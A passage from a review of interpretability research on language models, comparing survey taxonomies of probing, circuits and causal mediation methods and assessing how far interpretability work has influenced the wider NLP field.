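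Räuker, Ho and colleagues review over 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*, which covers neural networks in general. They classify methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. They place circuits under subnetworks and probing under representations. Within each category, they separate intrinsic methods, which developers apply during training, from post-hoc ones. "Intrinsic" only partly overlaps with "self-explaining". For example, training that makes a network sparser can make it easier to analyse, but the network still doesn't produce an explanation with each answer.

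This scheme lets an engineer quickly find methods for examining a particular component, but it would be less useful to a linguist because it separates studies of syntax according to the part of the network they examine. Räuker and colleagues want research to help engineers diagnose and repair models, and they call for benchmarks that test whether it does so.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, uses causal mediation to divide the field. It groups methods first by the kind of unit researchers intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the vector space, and then by how they search for the relevant units. Researchers can test every candidate when there are only a few. There are infinitely many directions, so searching them requires an optimisation method, such as a sparse autoencoder or the supervised search that did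 best in the circuit benchmark's tests of causal variables.

This gives the gender-bias study a central place. It also puts neurons and sparse autoencoder features in one scheme, so a reader can compare the drawbacks of each choice. Belinkov is again a co-author, so the review partly fills the gap left by the 2021 footnote. But it makes studies without an intervention secondary. Probes can help researchers choose where to intervene, but a reader interested in everything a model encodes would need another review.

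In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart start by asking why people need an explanation, what it explains and how. A developer who wants to fix an error and a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis need different explanations. Danilevsky and colleagues had also considered users, but as a single group. Calderon and Reichart keep the distinctions between local and global explanations and between post-hoc and intrinsic ones, and treat these as properties that suit some stakeholders better than others.

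The researchers collected thousands of papers from several fields and had a language model classify them to see which explanations people use. Explanations of a model's internal components were rare outside NLP. A language model can misclassify papers, so small differences between fields would mean little, but this is a broad pattern.

Of the later reviews, *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, by López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, is the closest to the 2020 primer on BERT. It reviews 160 works and sorts them by syntax, morphology, lexico-semantics and discourse. Unlike the primer, it covers many models and languages. This addresses two of the gaps described above but makes findings harder to compare, since two studies may disagree because they examined different models or languages. The review concentrates on pre-trained models with no further training for a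 task, so it contains little about chat assistants.

Most of these schemes still include probing under its own name, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it together with control tasks. Behavioural tests now receive less attention, because three of the four reviews concentrate on a model's internals. Someone looking for challenge sets would do better to start with Belinkov and Glass or with newer work on benchmarks. The survey by Lyu and colleagues, which compares methods by their faithfulness, remains a better guide to how far to trust an explanation.

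### Influence on the rest of the field

In 2021, Belinkov found few cases in which probing had led to a better model. The review does give some examples:

- Probes and other methods had shown that lower layers deal mainly with local information. Cao and colleagues therefore built a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately, so that a system can process the passage in advance.
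- An analysis of phonetic information in a speech-recognition network partly motivated Krishna and colleagues to train intermediate layers on phonetic labels.
- Research on redundant neurons led to a way of using fewer of them in new tasks. Sajjad and colleagues report that this made computation up to 6.2 times faster.

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues examined how common such influence is, which individual examples can't show. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from those published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. They also questioned 138 members of the NLP community and classified 556 papers by hand.

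Researchers outside interpretability and analysis often cited work from the subfield, which was central in the citation graph. Most respondents who commented on the work's value considered it important for progress in NLP. Many new methods built on its findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield usually cited such findings without being driven by them.

The last result helps correct the citation counts, since an author may cite a probing study as background but would have designed the same model without it. The questionnaire has its own weakness, because people who value this research may have been more willing to answer. The papers classified by hand are the strongest evidence, because the researchers could check how a cited finding was used.

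The results of Mosbach and colleagues are compatible with those of Calderon and Reichart, because analysis of internal components can influence people who build language models and still be rare in medicine or law. Users in those fields often cannot access a model's weights and mainly need to know whether they can rely on a particular answer.
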